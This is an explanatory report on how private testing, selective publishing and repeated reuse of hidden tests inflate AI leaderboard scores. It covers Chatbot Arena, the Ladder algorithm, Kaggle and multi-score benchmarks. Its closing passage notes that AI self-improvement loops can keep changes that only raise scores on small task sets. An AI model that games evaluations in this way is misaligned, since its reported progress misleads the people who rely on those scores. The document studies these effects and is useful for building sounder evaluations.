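Publishing the higher score would probably have overstated the model's true score by 8 or 9 points, about half the 17-point gap between the two results, because the best estimate of the true score is near their middle, at about 1060. The formula predicts an average overstatement of 6 points for two copies measured this precisely. Singh and colleagues call the experiment a "very conservative lower bound" on the gains from multiple submissions. That is reasonable for a developer with many variants, but one pair isn't enough to establish the average gain.

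Chance is a less convincing explanation for the 32B variants. If they were equally good, a gap as large as 38 points would appear only about 3% of the time, so Arena's voters probably did prefer one of them. The size of the true gap is very uncertain, since the intervals are consistent with anything from about 4 to 72 points. Singh and colleagues describe the two scores as "the extreme ends of the scores obtained", and if they took the readings when the gap was widest, chance could explain more of it.

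Two scores can differ by more than noise even when their intervals overlap slightly, as they do in the 32B result. It is unlikely that one score is far too high while the other is far too low, so the gap between them is less uncertain than comparing their intervals suggests.

Arena objected that Singh and colleagues had left out the confidence intervals, which the revised version of the audit includes. Arena quoted the 8B scores slightly differently, as 1069 and 1054, and said that they differed only by "expected statistical noise". Hays and colleagues also note that the intervals overlapped. Arena is right about the statistics, but the experiment was designed to demonstrate noise, and a developer who chooses the higher of two noisy scores benefits from that noise even if it is expected.

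Arena also said there was no evidence that the copies' rankings would differ, but whether they differ depends on the ranking method. In 2025, Arena's official rank took the intervals into account, so two copies with overlapping intervals could have had similar ranks even with four models between their scores. Ranked by score alone, they would be five places apart.

### Why one side says 11 points and the other 100

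The larger estimates come from a simulation by Singh and colleagues. They simulated votes for up to 50 private variants from a model family with an average true score of 1200, and recorded the highest score. The highest score rose as the number of variants grew.

Their paper gives two incompatible figures for the gain in score. The gain is about 100 points after testing 10 variants in a summary of the findings, but about 50 points after 20 variants in the main text, which describes the same plot. An appendix repeats the lower figure. The higher one is probably left over from an earlier version of the simulation, because Arena also mentioned 100 points when it criticized the original plot, although after 20 variants.

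That criticism is in a short technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, which Arena linked from its public reply. It says that the original simulation drew scores from a bell curve centred on 1200 and plotted the highest, without using the Bradley–Terry model, so the result depended entirely on how wide a curve the researchers had chosen. The revised paper describes simulated battles and fitted Bradley–Terry scores, which answers part of the complaint, but the researchers still had to choose how much the variants' true scores differed.

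We can work backwards to the spread of scores they must have assumed. A 50-point gain from 20 variants requires a standard deviation of about 27 points (50/1.87). Sampling error at 3,000 votes accounts for only 6 points, so nearly all of the spread has to come from real differences in quality. A 100-point gain from 10 variants would require a standard deviation of about 65 points, and two variants picked at random would typically differ by more than 70, which is wider than the gap between first and twentieth place on the March 2026 board. It is hard to believe that near-finished versions of the same model differ that much.

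Arena ran a different simulation, starting from real Arena data. It submitted up to 50 identical models and estimated each one's score from 3,000 votes. The highest score was around 11 points too high. Arena called this an order of magnitude smaller than the critics' claim, which is true of their 100-point figure, but 11 points is a little over a fifth of their 50-point figure. Arena has kept the 11-point estimate in the version of the reply on its current site.

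The two sides are close on the case of identical variants, which Singh and colleagues cover in their appendix. For 50 variants and 3,000 votes, Singh and colleagues get 17.7 points. They replace c(N) with the approximation √(2 ln N), and this approximation is always too high when errors are normal. For 50 variants it gives 2.80, while the exact value is 2.25. Correcting this lowers their answer to 14.3 points.

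Ties are one possible cause of the remaining difference between 14 and 11 points. A tie counts as half a win, so it adds less variance to the score than a win or a loss. If a third of the votes were ties, the standard error would fall by about 18% and the formula would give just under 12 points.

The table sets out which assumptions lead to which figure. The calculations for identical variants all use 3,000 votes.

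| Calculation | Variants | Spread of true scores (standard deviation) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena's simulation | 50 | none | about 11 points |
| Exact formula | 50 | none | about 14 points |
| Singh and colleagues, identical variants | 50 | none | 17.7 points |
| Singh and colleagues, main text | 20 | about 26 points (implied) | about 50 points |
| Singh and colleagues, worked example | 50 | 20 points (assumed) | about 56 points |
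| Singh and colleagues, summary of findings | 10 | about 65 points (implied) | about 100 points |

The worked example uses the same approximation. With the exact value of c(50), a spread of 20 points would give a gain of about 47 points.

Most of the dispute is therefore about what counts as bias. Singh and colleagues consider different variants the more realistic case and include identical ones "for completeness". Arena replies that finding a better variant is a legitimate use of a benchmark and that only the gain from luck should count as bias. Under that narrower definition, Singh and colleagues' own method supports a figure much closer to Arena's than to their headline figure.

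Arena's estimate of 11 points also relies on a favourable assumption. The note says that models on the site have at least 3,000 votes, but Arena was then listing privately tested models after 2,000, and a private test can now end after 1,000. The bias is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of votes, so it would be about 13 points at 2,000 votes and 19 at 1,000. With Meta's 27 variants instead of 50, it would be about 17 points at 1,000 votes.

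An advantage of that size can reverse the order of two models. Singh and colleagues illustrate this with a second simulation, in which a developer with a weaker family of models tests several in private and overtakes a stronger rival that submits only one. The conference slides by Singh, Nan and colleagues include this simulation and the Aya experiment but do not give the gain in points. The formula gives the gain when all the variants are equally good and any advantage comes from luck. With 27 such variants and 1,000 votes on each, a developer would have a roughly even chance of outscoring a single rival whose true score was 22 points higher.

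## When the chosen variant really is better

A developer's variants usually differ in quality, so publishing the top scorer partly selects for a better model. Arena defends private testing on this ground. In its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, it accuses its critics of confusing real differences between variants with the luck of being scored on a limited number of votes. It does not object to developers benefiting from the real differences, since "helping select the best model is part of a benchmark's job". In its *FAQ*, Arena also tells voters that AI companies privately compare many variations before a release, and that testing them on Arena gives the public some influence over which one comes out.

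Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. A developer's variants differ in how much users like them.
2. Private testing finds the best variant, or one close to it.
3. After release, fresh votes remove any luck that helped the winner.
4. A model that scores higher on Arena is a better model.

If all four conditions hold, the leaderboard score accurately measures a better model, and nobody has been misled.

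### How much of the gain is real

Variants probably do differ. Singh and colleagues write that developers typically end up with several candidates that are similar overall but good at different tasks, because they tuned them differently. Outsiders can't see those candidates' scores, but they can compare the scores of a model's released versions. *Arena-Rank*, Arena's post introducing its ranking software, lists three versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with scores of 1124, 1098 and 1075. After allowing for sampling error, these imply that the versions' true scores have a standard deviation of about 24 points. The two Aya variants that scored 38 points apart suggest a similar figure, though a single pair is very weak evidence. Google released its three versions one after another, so they may well differ more than variants that a developer tests side by side.

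To separate real improvement from luck, let t be the standard deviation of the variants' true scores and s the standard error of each private test. If the true scores and the test errors are independent and both follow bell curves, the private scores have a standard deviation of √(t² + s²). The highest of N scores is c(N) × √(t² + s²) above the family's average, where c(N) is the multiplier from the previous section, about 2.00 for 27 variants.

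Real differences account for a share t²/(t² + s²) of the variance in the private scores. For bell curves, the same share of any variant's lead over the average is real, on average, and the rest is luck. Multiplying the winner's lead by each share gives

$$\text{real gain} = \frac{c(N)\,t^2}{\sqrt{t^2+s^2}}, \qquad \text{luck} = \frac{c(N)\,s^2}{\sqrt{t^2+s^2}}$$

With 27 variants, t = 15 and s = 6, the winner's private score is about 32 points above the family average, of which about 28 points are real and 4 to 5 are luck. The table shows how this split changes when the number of variants stays at 27. A standard error of 6 corresponds to about 3,350 votes per variant, and a standard error of 11 to about 1,000.

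| Spread of true scores (t) | Real gain, s = 6 | Luck, s = 6 | Real gain, s = 11 | Luck, s = 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0 | 12 | 0 | 22 |
| 5 points | 6 | 9 | 4 | 20 |
| 10 points | 17 | 6 | 13 | 16 |
| 15 points | 28 | 4 | 24 | 13 |
| 20 points | 38 | 3 | 35 | 11 |

Luck adds most to the chosen variant's score when the variants are equally good, and adds less as they differ more in quality. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* proves a related result that if none of a developer's variants is truly better than a rival's model, a convincing but false lead is most likely when every variant is exactly as good as the rival.

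Arena is right that luck would be a smaller problem among realistic variants than among identical ones. The Decoder reports that Arena accused the critics of unrealistically assuming equally strong variants, but this accusation fits Arena's own simulation better than the audit's main simulation, which gave the variants different true scores.

The share of the winner's lead that is luck also depends on the number of votes. Half of the lead is luck when t equals s, so after a test of 1,000 votes, luck outweighs real improvement unless the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of more than 11 points. With 27 similar variants and 1,000 votes on each, a developer could gain about 20 points with hardly any improvement. This contradicts Arena's claim, also made in its reply to the audit, that any non-trivial boost must come from substantial improvements to the model.

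Private testing is also fairly good at finding the best variant. If t is 15, the truly best of 27 variants is on average 30 points above the family average. The variant that wins the private test is on average 28 points above the family average when the standard error s is 6, and 24 points above when s is 11. With only two variants, the higher scorer is the better one 88% of the time when s is 6 and 80% of the time when s is 11. So the first two premises hold up well for a family with a spread like this one, even when the tests are short.

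### Whether fresh votes remove the luck

In its note, Arena calls the bias from luck "asymptotically zero", meaning that it approaches zero as fresh votes accumulate. The speed of this decline depends on what Arena does with the votes the developer used to choose the variant.

If Arena drops the votes used to choose the variant, the score keeps none of the luck that helped the variant get chosen. The new votes played no part in the choice, so their errors are as likely to lower the model's score as to raise it. Xu and colleagues relied on the same principle when they used half of each benchmark's tasks to find the leader and rescored it on the other half.

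If Arena pools the old votes with the new ones, the old error stays in the average and the new votes only dilute it. With n₀ votes from before the choice and n₁ from after it,

$$\text{remaining luck} = \text{initial luck} \times \frac{n_0}{n_0+n_1}$$

When a score combines 3,000 old votes with 2,000 new ones, 60% of the boost from luck remains, so the 4 to 5 points in the example above would fall to just under 3.

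| Fresh votes | Luck remaining after a 3,000-vote test | Luck remaining after a 1,000-vote test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 2,000 | 60% | 33% |
| 7,000 | 30% | 13% |
| 27,000 | 10% | 4% |

With a shorter private test, luck inflates the chosen variant's score more at first, but fresh votes reduce that inflation sooner. For 27 equally good variants, these two effects nearly cancel out after 2,000 fresh votes, when the published score would still be 7 to 8 points too high on average whether the private test had used 1,000 votes or 3,000.

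Arena is still right that the luck in a pooled score would mostly fade in the long run. Hays and colleagues noted that some models collect tens of thousands of votes, and little of the luck would remain by then. This luck also shrinks faster than ordinary sampling error, which falls only with the square root of the number of votes. But much of the publicity comes at launch, when a pooled score would contain the most luck.

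Arena would have a reasonable case for pooling old and new votes, because discarding votes makes a score less precise. In the example with 27 variants and t = 15, a score based only on 2,000 new votes would typically be about 8 points from the truth. Including 3,000 old votes would typically bring the error below 6 points, even with the luck left over from selection. But that luck always favours developers who tested several variants, whereas ordinary sampling error favours no one in particular.

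Arena doesn't state which method it uses, but it appears to pool the old and new votes. In its reply to the audit, it said that it would label some scores provisional until it had collected an "additional" 2,000 fresh votes. Scores had until then included votes from the testing period, so "additional" suggests that the fresh votes would be added to those. Neither the *LMArena Leaderboard Policy* (2025) nor Arena's current policy mentions removing the old votes. The current policy allows a preliminary score based on votes from before the release, so those votes must count at first. Arena could drop them when it removes the label, but the policy doesn't require it to.

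Arena can drop old votes from a model's score. According to its changelog, on July 12, 2026 it limited claude-fable-5's scores on four boards to votes from July 1 onwards. The model had joined three of those boards on June 10. Arena gave no reason for the change, and nothing in the entry connects it to private testing. But Arena would have had less reason to announce the change for a single model if it routinely discarded early votes.

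Outsiders can't settle the question by reading the published ranking code, because Arena deliberately separated the code that calculates scores from the system that decides which votes to include. In the 2025 policy, Arena promised to release all the votes behind the public leaderboard from July 1 of that year, so that anyone could reproduce it. In the current policy, it promises only a fraction of the platform's data. A researcher who had dated votes and the models' private labels could calculate a score with and without the pre-release votes and see which matched the leaderboard.

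Even if Arena does pool, the 60% figure is only approximate. Arena announced in July 2025 that it would give less weight to battles that appear more often in the data, so old votes could count for somewhat more or less than their share of the total, depending on which opponents the model faced before and after its release.

### Whether better on Arena means better

New votes come from the same community as the old ones, so they can't correct for that community's tastes. A variant that wins because Arena's users like its manner will keep winning after release. The calculation above treats its advantage as entirely real, though it may not be a better model in any wider sense.

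Singh and colleagues tested how far a developer could raise its results by training on Arena data. They fine-tuned three versions of a 7-billion-parameter base model from Cohere, each on about 166,000 examples. One version used no Arena data, and the others drew 30% and 70% of their examples from Arena battles. The remaining examples came from Cohere's collection of instructions, mathematics, code and multilingual text.

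The researchers then tested the three versions on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult English requests that Arena's users had written. OpenAI's GPT-4o compared each answer with one from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta model of similar size. They also ran MMLU to see whether any improvement carried over to a different kind of test.

| Share of Arena data | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
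| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, from 23.5% to 49.9%, an increase far too large to be due to chance in a sample of 500 requests. If these were Arena votes, the same increase against the same opponent would raise the score by about 200 points. Singh and colleagues consider the result a conservative estimate because they trained each version only once and did not search for the best settings.

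Arena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed test with 500 items and an AI judge, so the result is no evidence of how people vote on live requests. Singh and colleagues had chosen it because Arena's own researchers designed it to imitate the leaderboard, and because its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's. But that correlation was measured across models that differ in many ways, and a test that ranks such models correctly could still exaggerate the progress of a model trained on requests very similar to those in the test.

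There is also evidence that AI judges and Arena's voters assess answers differently. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) compared seven AI judges with Arena's human votes and found differences in how they responded to an answer's length, creativity and use of bold text. All seven judges differed from the voters on length, and the gap was almost four times as large for the smallest version of GPT-4.1 as for the full one. GPT-4o was not among the seven, but the smaller GPT-4o mini was. Arena's objection is therefore a good reason not to read the 112% as a gain in Arena score, but it doesn't make a gain of zero on Arena likely.

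The MMLU results are harder to interpret than the audit suggests. Singh and colleagues take them as a sign that training on Arena data may cause overfitting, where a model learns the peculiarities of one test at the expense of general ability. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so the standard error is about 0.4 points and the drop from 66.5% to 64.4% is probably not due to chance. But the model trained on the most Arena data scored only 0.6 points below the one trained on none. MMLU also tests knowledge through multiple-choice questions, so a model could become much better at writing helpful answers without scoring any higher. The experiment shows that the gains were specific to some kinds of task, but they may still have been useful.

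A developer can benefit from Arena conversations without training on them directly. Singh and colleagues point out that it could use them to decide how to weight its other training data, or to produce artificial examples in the same style. Private testing gives a developer more of these conversations. When the researchers raised the number of their own variants on the site from one to three, the share of requests they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Arena counters that around 70% of each month's requests are new, so no developer can plan for them. This turnover makes the questions hard to memorise, but a developer can still learn what sort of answer users prefer.

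### Style and tone

Researchers have measured some of those preferences. *RSI Arena* (2026), which describes a separate voting platform that uses Arena's method, found that people favoured longer and more heavily formatted answers. Arena corrects for this with what it calls style control, which has been the default view of its leaderboard since May 2025. Style control adds a term to the Bradley–Terry model:

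$$\log\frac{P(A \text{ beats } B)}{P(B \text{ beats } A)} = \xi_A - \xi_B + \gamma\cdot(z_A - z_B)$$

Here z contains the length of an answer and its counts of headers, list items and bold passages, and γ measures how much each of them sways voters. Both γ and the strengths ξ are estimated together from the votes. If voters tend to choose the longer of two answers whichever models wrote them, γ captures that tendency, and a model gains less from simply writing at length. A developer who selects the variant with the most bullet points should therefore gain less than before.

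Style control can only adjust for features that someone has measured. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) examined a wider range of features in about 137,000 votes on 116 models from Compar:IA, a French arena with government support. The study measured emoji, readability, sentence structure and variety of vocabulary as well as length and formatting. Bold text and a varied vocabulary were the two features most consistently associated with winning, but Arena's style control includes only bold text.

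A feature can be associated with winning without being a bias. People who write well tend to use a wider vocabulary, and a clear list can make instructions easier to follow. According to the French study, earlier work on Arena's style control also could not determine whether style was distorting the votes or was part of what made an answer good. If style is partly what makes an answer good, removing all of its influence would penalise models for being clear.

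Tone is even harder to separate from quality. The best-known example is the experimental Llama 4 Maverick. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that the released model lacked the expressive, emoji-filled answers users had seen from the experimental version in Arena battles. Arena treats tone and emotional resonance as components of human preference, and has been working on ways to measure them separately. It has also called it "a positive thing" when pre-release testing helps developers optimise for what millions of people prefer. That view is reasonable for a conversational product, but less convincing for someone who wants a model to check contracts and may find the same expressiveness a nuisance.

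Arena's data suggests that these tastes last long enough for a developer to learn them. In *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, an analysis of votes from April to July 2025, Arena found that the influence of style was fairly stable over time. It varied more across uses, and in August 2025 Arena stopped applying style control by default on its web search leaderboard after finding that style affected votes differently there.

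The same analysis shows that a model's standing can depend on what came earlier in a conversation. Arena lets users continue a conversation after voting and passes the winning answer on to a new pair of models. Google's Gemini models did worse in these later rounds than in the first, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better. The drop for Gemini models was smaller when another Gemini model had written the preceding answer. In May 2026 Arena found that models in its converted chats had a similar advantage when the earlier answers came from the same company's models, and it added a correction. A private test therefore finds the variant that does best in Arena's mix of conversations at the time.

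That mix is unusual in other ways. Singh and colleagues report that Arena limited requests to 12,000 characters, which rules out many long documents, and that its users are disproportionately software developers. They also cite an analysis of 33,000 Arena conversations, which included dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer.

The Decoder quotes Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI and Tesla, who became "a bit suspicious" of Arena when a Gemini model led it by a wide margin but did worse than he expected when he used it. He found Claude 3.5 among the best models for everyday work, although it ranked much lower. One expert's experience is weak evidence about millions of users, but it illustrates how a model can have an accurate Arena score and still disappoint someone who relies on it.

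The earlier formula can show how much this might matter. Suppose the 15-point spread between variants has two independent sources: general usefulness, with a standard deviation of 12 points, and a manner that Arena's voters happen to like, with a standard deviation of 9 (12² + 9² = 15²). With 27 variants and s = 6, about 18 points of the winner's 32-point lead would then come from usefulness, 10 from manner and 4 to 5 from luck. Fresh votes would eventually remove the luck but not the 10 points from manner. The figures of 12 and 9 are invented, and nobody outside the companies could replace them with measured ones.

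### When rivals have only one try

If Arena dropped all the old votes and its users' tastes were exactly the right measure of quality, the published score would be an accurate estimate of how good the released model is, but it could still give a misleading impression of the developer.

Two equally capable developers might each have a family of variants whose true scores average 1300, with a standard deviation of 15. One tests 27 variants on Arena and releases the winner, which has a true score of about 1328. The other picks a variant without any useful information about what Arena's voters prefer, so the model it releases has a true score of 1300 on average. Users would prefer the first developer's model 54% of the time, and near the top of the March 2026 board it would rank roughly nine places higher. This lead is a real difference in true score rather than luck, even though the two developers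 are equally good at building models. The same effect partly explains how a weaker family overtakes a stronger one in the audit's simulation.

The size of the advantage depends on how the second developer chooses its variant. Companies have their own tests and can pay people to compare answers. If the second developer's internal results correlated at 0.5 with true Arena scores, using them to pick the best of 27 variants would raise its score to about 1315 and reduce the gap to 13 points. The advantage from private testing is therefore largest over developers who can't afford their own good human evaluations, such as academic groups.

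Some developers test more variants than others, which distorts the comparison. The distortion would disappear if every developer had 27 tries. Arena scores measure only the differences between models, so if every developer gained 28 points, nobody's lead would change.

Arena replied that larger companies test more models because they develop more, which is partly fair. A company that trains 27 serious candidates has done more work than one that trains a single model, and users benefit when it finds the best of them. But it relies on other people's votes to find that model. At 3,000 votes each, 27 variants would use 81,000 votes, about a third of all the votes Arena had collected by January 2024.

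Someone choosing a chatbot can ignore how many variants the developer tried, as long as the score is accurate for the model on offer, but an investor who treats the ranking as evidence of which company does better research needs to know that number.

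## Learning from repeated scores on a hidden test

The calculations so far assume that a developer built all its variants before seeing any scores, so the scores could only help it choose among them. In private iteration, the developer also uses the scores to build new variants. If every submission is tested on the same hidden questions, this is adaptive reuse of the test, and it can inflate the published score much more than best-of-N selection does.

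### How scores give away the answers

Suppose a test has 4,000 yes-or-no questions and a secret answer key. A participant submits a list of answers and gets back the percentage that are correct, reported precisely enough to show the effect of changing one answer. If the participant changes one answer, the new answer is right if the score rises by 0.025 percentage points and wrong if it falls by that much. By repeating this for each question, the participant could work out the whole key in about 4,000 submissions.

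A developer who can't see the questions has to vary whole models instead of single answers, but the scores still show which changes happened to suit those questions. *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015), a blog post about a research paper of the same name, describes how this happens without bad intent. A team pushes its current approach further after a better score and tries something else after a worse one. Once the team changes its model because of a score, the model is no longer independent of the test, so the usual error bars don't apply and the score can keep rising without the model improving.

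If a developer fixes N variants in advance, the damage is limited. With probability at least 1 − δ, every one of the N scores on a test of n questions is within

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the truth. For 4,000 questions and δ = 0.05, this gives 3.6 percentage points for 1,000 variants and 4.7 points for a million. The number of variants hardly matters because it appears only inside a logarithm.

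With adaptive reuse, the error can grow in proportion to √(N/n) instead. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, demonstrate this with a participant who knows nothing about the subject and only guesses:

1. The participant submits N lists of random answers.
2. The participant keeps the lists that scored at least 50%.
3. For each question, the participant gives the answer that most of the kept lists gave, and submits the result.

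On a test of 4,000 questions, a kept list is right about 50.6% of the time on average. The kept lists all match the same answer key slightly more often than chance, and their mistakes are unrelated, so a majority vote adds up the small advantages and cancels much of the noise. The table compares the expected score of this vote with that of the luckiest single list. All of these answers are random guesses, with a true accuracy of 50%.

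| Random lists submitted | Highest single score | Score of the majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52.0% | 53.6% |
| 1,000 | 52.6% | 61.1% |
| 4,000 | 52.9% | 71.4% |

Only the final submission depends on earlier scores, so a single round of learning is enough. Rounding the scores doesn't help much, since Blum and Hardt's result still holds when organisers round to the nearest 1/√n, about 1.6 points here. In their experiment, the final list did no better than chance on another 8,000 test questions that didn't count towards the scores.

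### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy is to publish fewer scores. Their algorithm, the Ladder, uses a margin η that the organisers set in advance:

1. When a submission arrives, the algorithm computes its score on the hidden test.
2. If this score beats the last published score by more than η, the board publishes the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of η.
3. Otherwise, the board repeats the old score.

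The first submission always gets a score. With a margin of one percentage point, six submissions might go like this:

| Submission | Score on the hidden test | Score it has to beat | Published score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.7% | none | 76% |
| 2 | 76.6% | 77% | 76% |
| 3 | 77.3% | 77% | 77% |
| 4 | 77.8% | 78% | 77% |
| 5 | 75.0% | 78% | 77% |
| 6 | 78.4% | 78% | 78% |

The fourth submission was almost three points better than the fifth, but the participant gets the same reply to both. Someone who submits random lists therefore can't tell which ones scored slightly above half and which slightly below. Among 1,000 random lists, about 500 would score above half, but on average only seven or eight would set a new record, even if the margin were zero.

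The proof counts the histories of published scores that a participant could see. With a one-point margin, the published score can change only about 100 times, so a short list of when it changed, and to what, describes the whole history. Each submission depends on the history so far, so the limited number of histories also limits the number of different submissions the participant could make. Blum and Hardt treat all of these possible submissions as variants fixed in advance and apply the formula for fixed variants.

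A wider margin shortens this list but makes the published score cruder. At the best compromise, the published score stays within an error of order

$$\left(\frac{\log(Nn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

of the true score of the best submission so far. N is back inside a logarithm, as it was for fixed variants. Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can guarantee an error smaller than order √(log N / n), even for variants fixed in advance, so the Ladder is fairly close to the best possible.

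The guarantee is weak at realistic sizes. For 4,000 questions and 1,000 submissions, the theorem allows an error of more than 20 percentage points, but the algorithm does far better in practice. Even when Blum and Hardt adapted the guessing attack to exploit a version that sets its own margin, the published score was off by no more than they would expect from the luckiest of the random lists.

That version publishes a new score only if it beats the old best by more than one standard error of the difference between the two. On 500 tasks, if the two models disagree on 50, the new one would need to score about 1.4 points higher. More than half of the new records on SWE-bench Verified in 2025 improved the score by less than that, so a board with this rule would probably have left most of them out. Some of those models may have been real improvements, but their developers would have had to make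 a larger one before the board published a new score.

Blum and Hardt tested the algorithm by replaying 1,785 submissions from 200 teams to a photo-rating contest on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. The ranking barely changed, and the few swaps near the top involved models whose scores were too close to tell apart.

Later work found two weaknesses in the Ladder. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports that it can overfit severely when the test is small. Also, if each team has its own running best, a team with several accounts gets several sets of replies. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) gives a guarantee for this case, but it requires the number of test questions to grow in proportion to the number of accounts. For a developer with 27 accounts, the test would have to be about 27 times as large for the same guarantee.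 To avoid this, Blum and Hardt suggest that the organisers run one Ladder for each rank on the board instead of one for each team.

### The reusable holdout

Hardt also worked on a more general problem with a different group. A scientist can set aside some data, called a holdout set, to check findings, but can normally use it only once, because any later analysis may depend on the first result. In August 2015, *The reusable holdout*, a paper in *Science* by Dwork, Feldman, Hardt and colleagues, proposed a way to use it many times.

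Their algorithm, Thresholdout, compares a model's average result on the training data with its result on the holdout. If the two are close, say within four percentage points, it returns the training result, so the analyst learns only that the holdout result is close to it. Otherwise, it returns the holdout result plus random noise. Adding noise is a technique from differential privacy, a set of methods for publishing statistics about a group without revealing much about any one member. The noise limits what the analyst can learn about any single data point, so they can't tailor a model to it.

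To show the danger, Dwork and colleagues built classifiers to predict coin-flip labels from 10,000 random attributes. They chose attributes that correlated with the label in both the training data and the holdout, then tested the classifiers on the same holdout. With 500 attributes, accuracy on the holdout was over 63%, though the true accuracy was 50%. Thresholdout's estimates stayed accurate to within its stated tolerance.

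*The Generic Holdout* compares how many questions an analyst can safely ask of n data points. The number is exponential in n if the analyst fixes the questions in advance, proportional to n under ordinary adaptive reuse, and proportional to n² with the reusable holdout. The n² limit covers only questions where the model has overfitted the training data, since the others reveal very little. In the technical version, *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) by Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, each such question uses up part of a budget, and the algorithm stops answering when it runs out. Hardt recommends the Ladder for leaderboards because it is more accurate there.

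### Little overfitting on Kaggle

The theory describes the worst case, and for years the evidence suggested that ordinary practice was far from it. Researchers could check this on Kaggle, which splits each test into a public and a private part. Participants submit answers to the whole test without knowing which questions belong to which part. During the competition they see only their public scores, and the private part decides the final ranking. If participants had overfitted the public part, their private scores should be lower than their public ones.

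*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared public and private scores across 120 classification competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. The 34 competitions scored by simple accuracy allowed a closer analysis. Their average gaps between public and private accuracy were mostly between −2 and +2 percentage points, and were negative about as often as positive, as expected if chance had caused them. Five competitions had larger gaps, but these had very small tests or a split that wasn't properly random.

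Overfitting should be worst among the submissions with the highest public scores, so Roelofs and colleagues looked at the top 10% separately. In the four competitions with the most submissions, the gaps there were about one point or less. Gaps too large to put down to chance turned up more often than expected, especially near the top, so some overfitting probably occurred. Its effect was small, even in a competition with 35,000 submissions. The researchers suggest 10,000 questions as a reasonable minimum for a test that many people will reuse.

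Blum and Hardt had already offered an explanation. Someone who uses the test only to check whether the latest model is clearly better than the previous best in effect follows the Ladder's rule, even though nothing requires it. They still see the small fluctuations in the scores but don't act on them.

One exception was the Higgs boson challenge, a Kaggle competition with nearly 2,000 participants, where one team adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) reports that the team ranked first on the public leaderboard and eighth on the final one. *MLE-bench* (2024), which tests AI agents on past Kaggle competitions, compares the agents with the private leaderboards because its makers found that some human submissions had overfitted the public ones.

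Kaggle's record is only partly reassuring for AI leaderboards. A Kaggle participant gains nothing by overfitting the public part of the test, because the private part decides the prizes, whereas an AI developer often benefits from the public score itself. Kaggle also limits how often participants can submit, and many of its tests were far larger than the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. A one-point error did little harm on Kaggle but would be enough to change the leader on many AI benchmarks.

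### Benchmarks that report several scores

Many AI benchmarks report a score for each of several tasks, and users can weight the scores as they like. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) shows that this weakens the protection the Ladder relies on. When there is only one score, most submissions fail to set a record, so a developer learns little from them, but a submission with several scores can be the best under some weighting even if its average is unremarkable.

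Suppose three models arrive in turn. The first scores 90% on coding and 10% on writing, the second scores 60% on both, and the third scores 10% on coding and 90% on writing. The second model takes the lead if the tasks have equal weight, and the third takes the lead if only writing counts. All three models set a record and produce new information on a board that covers all weightings, but the third does neither on a board that ranks by the average.

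Allouah and Duchi work out how large the test must be to keep the best score accurate, to a fixed accuracy, under every possible weighting of the tasks. If the number of tasks stays fixed, the required size grows with log N, where N is the number of submissions. If the number of tasks is at least a constant multiple of log N, it grows with √N, as in general adaptive reuse. Going from a thousand submissions to a million doubles log N but increases √N about 32-fold. The √N growth remains even if the leaderboard publishes only the name of an approximate winner under each weighting.

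They then used a method similar to the random guesses to attack archived results from four language-model benchmarks. They built thousands of routers, each of which used a random rule to send every question to one of two existing models with different strengths. After seeing the routers' scores, they combined the promising ones into a final router by majority vote. They split each benchmark's questions, using one part for the attack and holding out another to check the result.

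The researchers compared two kinds of feedback. Under single-score feedback, the attacker saw a router's average score only if it set a new record. Under multi-score feedback, the attacker saw a router's score on each task unless an earlier submission was at least as good on every task and better on at least one. A false win is a trial in which the final router ranked first among the benchmark's real models on the reused questions but not on the held-out ones.

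| Benchmark | False wins, multi-score | False wins, single-score | Score gap, multi-score | Score gap, single-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 93.2% | 56.0% | 6.4 points | 3.9 points |
| LiveBench | 88.4% | 76.0% | 10.5 points | 7.2 points |
| HELM Lite | 99.2% | 0.8% | 4.6 points | 2.0 points |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 100% | 61.2% | 11.9 points | 3.5 points |

The score gap is the largest difference during a trial between the best published score and the best held-out score. Nine trials in ten had a gap no larger than the figure shown. The final router never ranked first on the held-out questions, so every first place it won was false.

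Single-score feedback was safer, but the attack still produced false winners in almost half the trials on average. Like the Ladder, this feedback revealed a score only when it set a record, but it didn't require a minimum improvement. When Allouah and Duchi required an improvement of more than half a percentage point on HELM Capabilities, false wins fell to 8.4% with single-score feedback but only to 66.8% with multi-score feedback. They also propose a Frontier Ladder, which accepts a result only if it clearly improves the best score under some weighting, and adds noise to what it stores. It needs a larger test as the number of ways to improve grows, so it can't avoid the √N growth when there are many tasks.

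The attacker deliberately searched for noise, and Allouah and Duchi say they don't know how often ordinary development runs into the same problem. Their results show that Kaggle's good record with single scores doesn't establish that benchmarks with many scores are equally safe.

### Automated self-improvement

Some AI systems now run this kind of search on their own, without anyone intending to game a score. They propose a change to their own instructions or code, score it on a small set of tasks, and keep it if the score goes up. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured how much of the reported progress was real.

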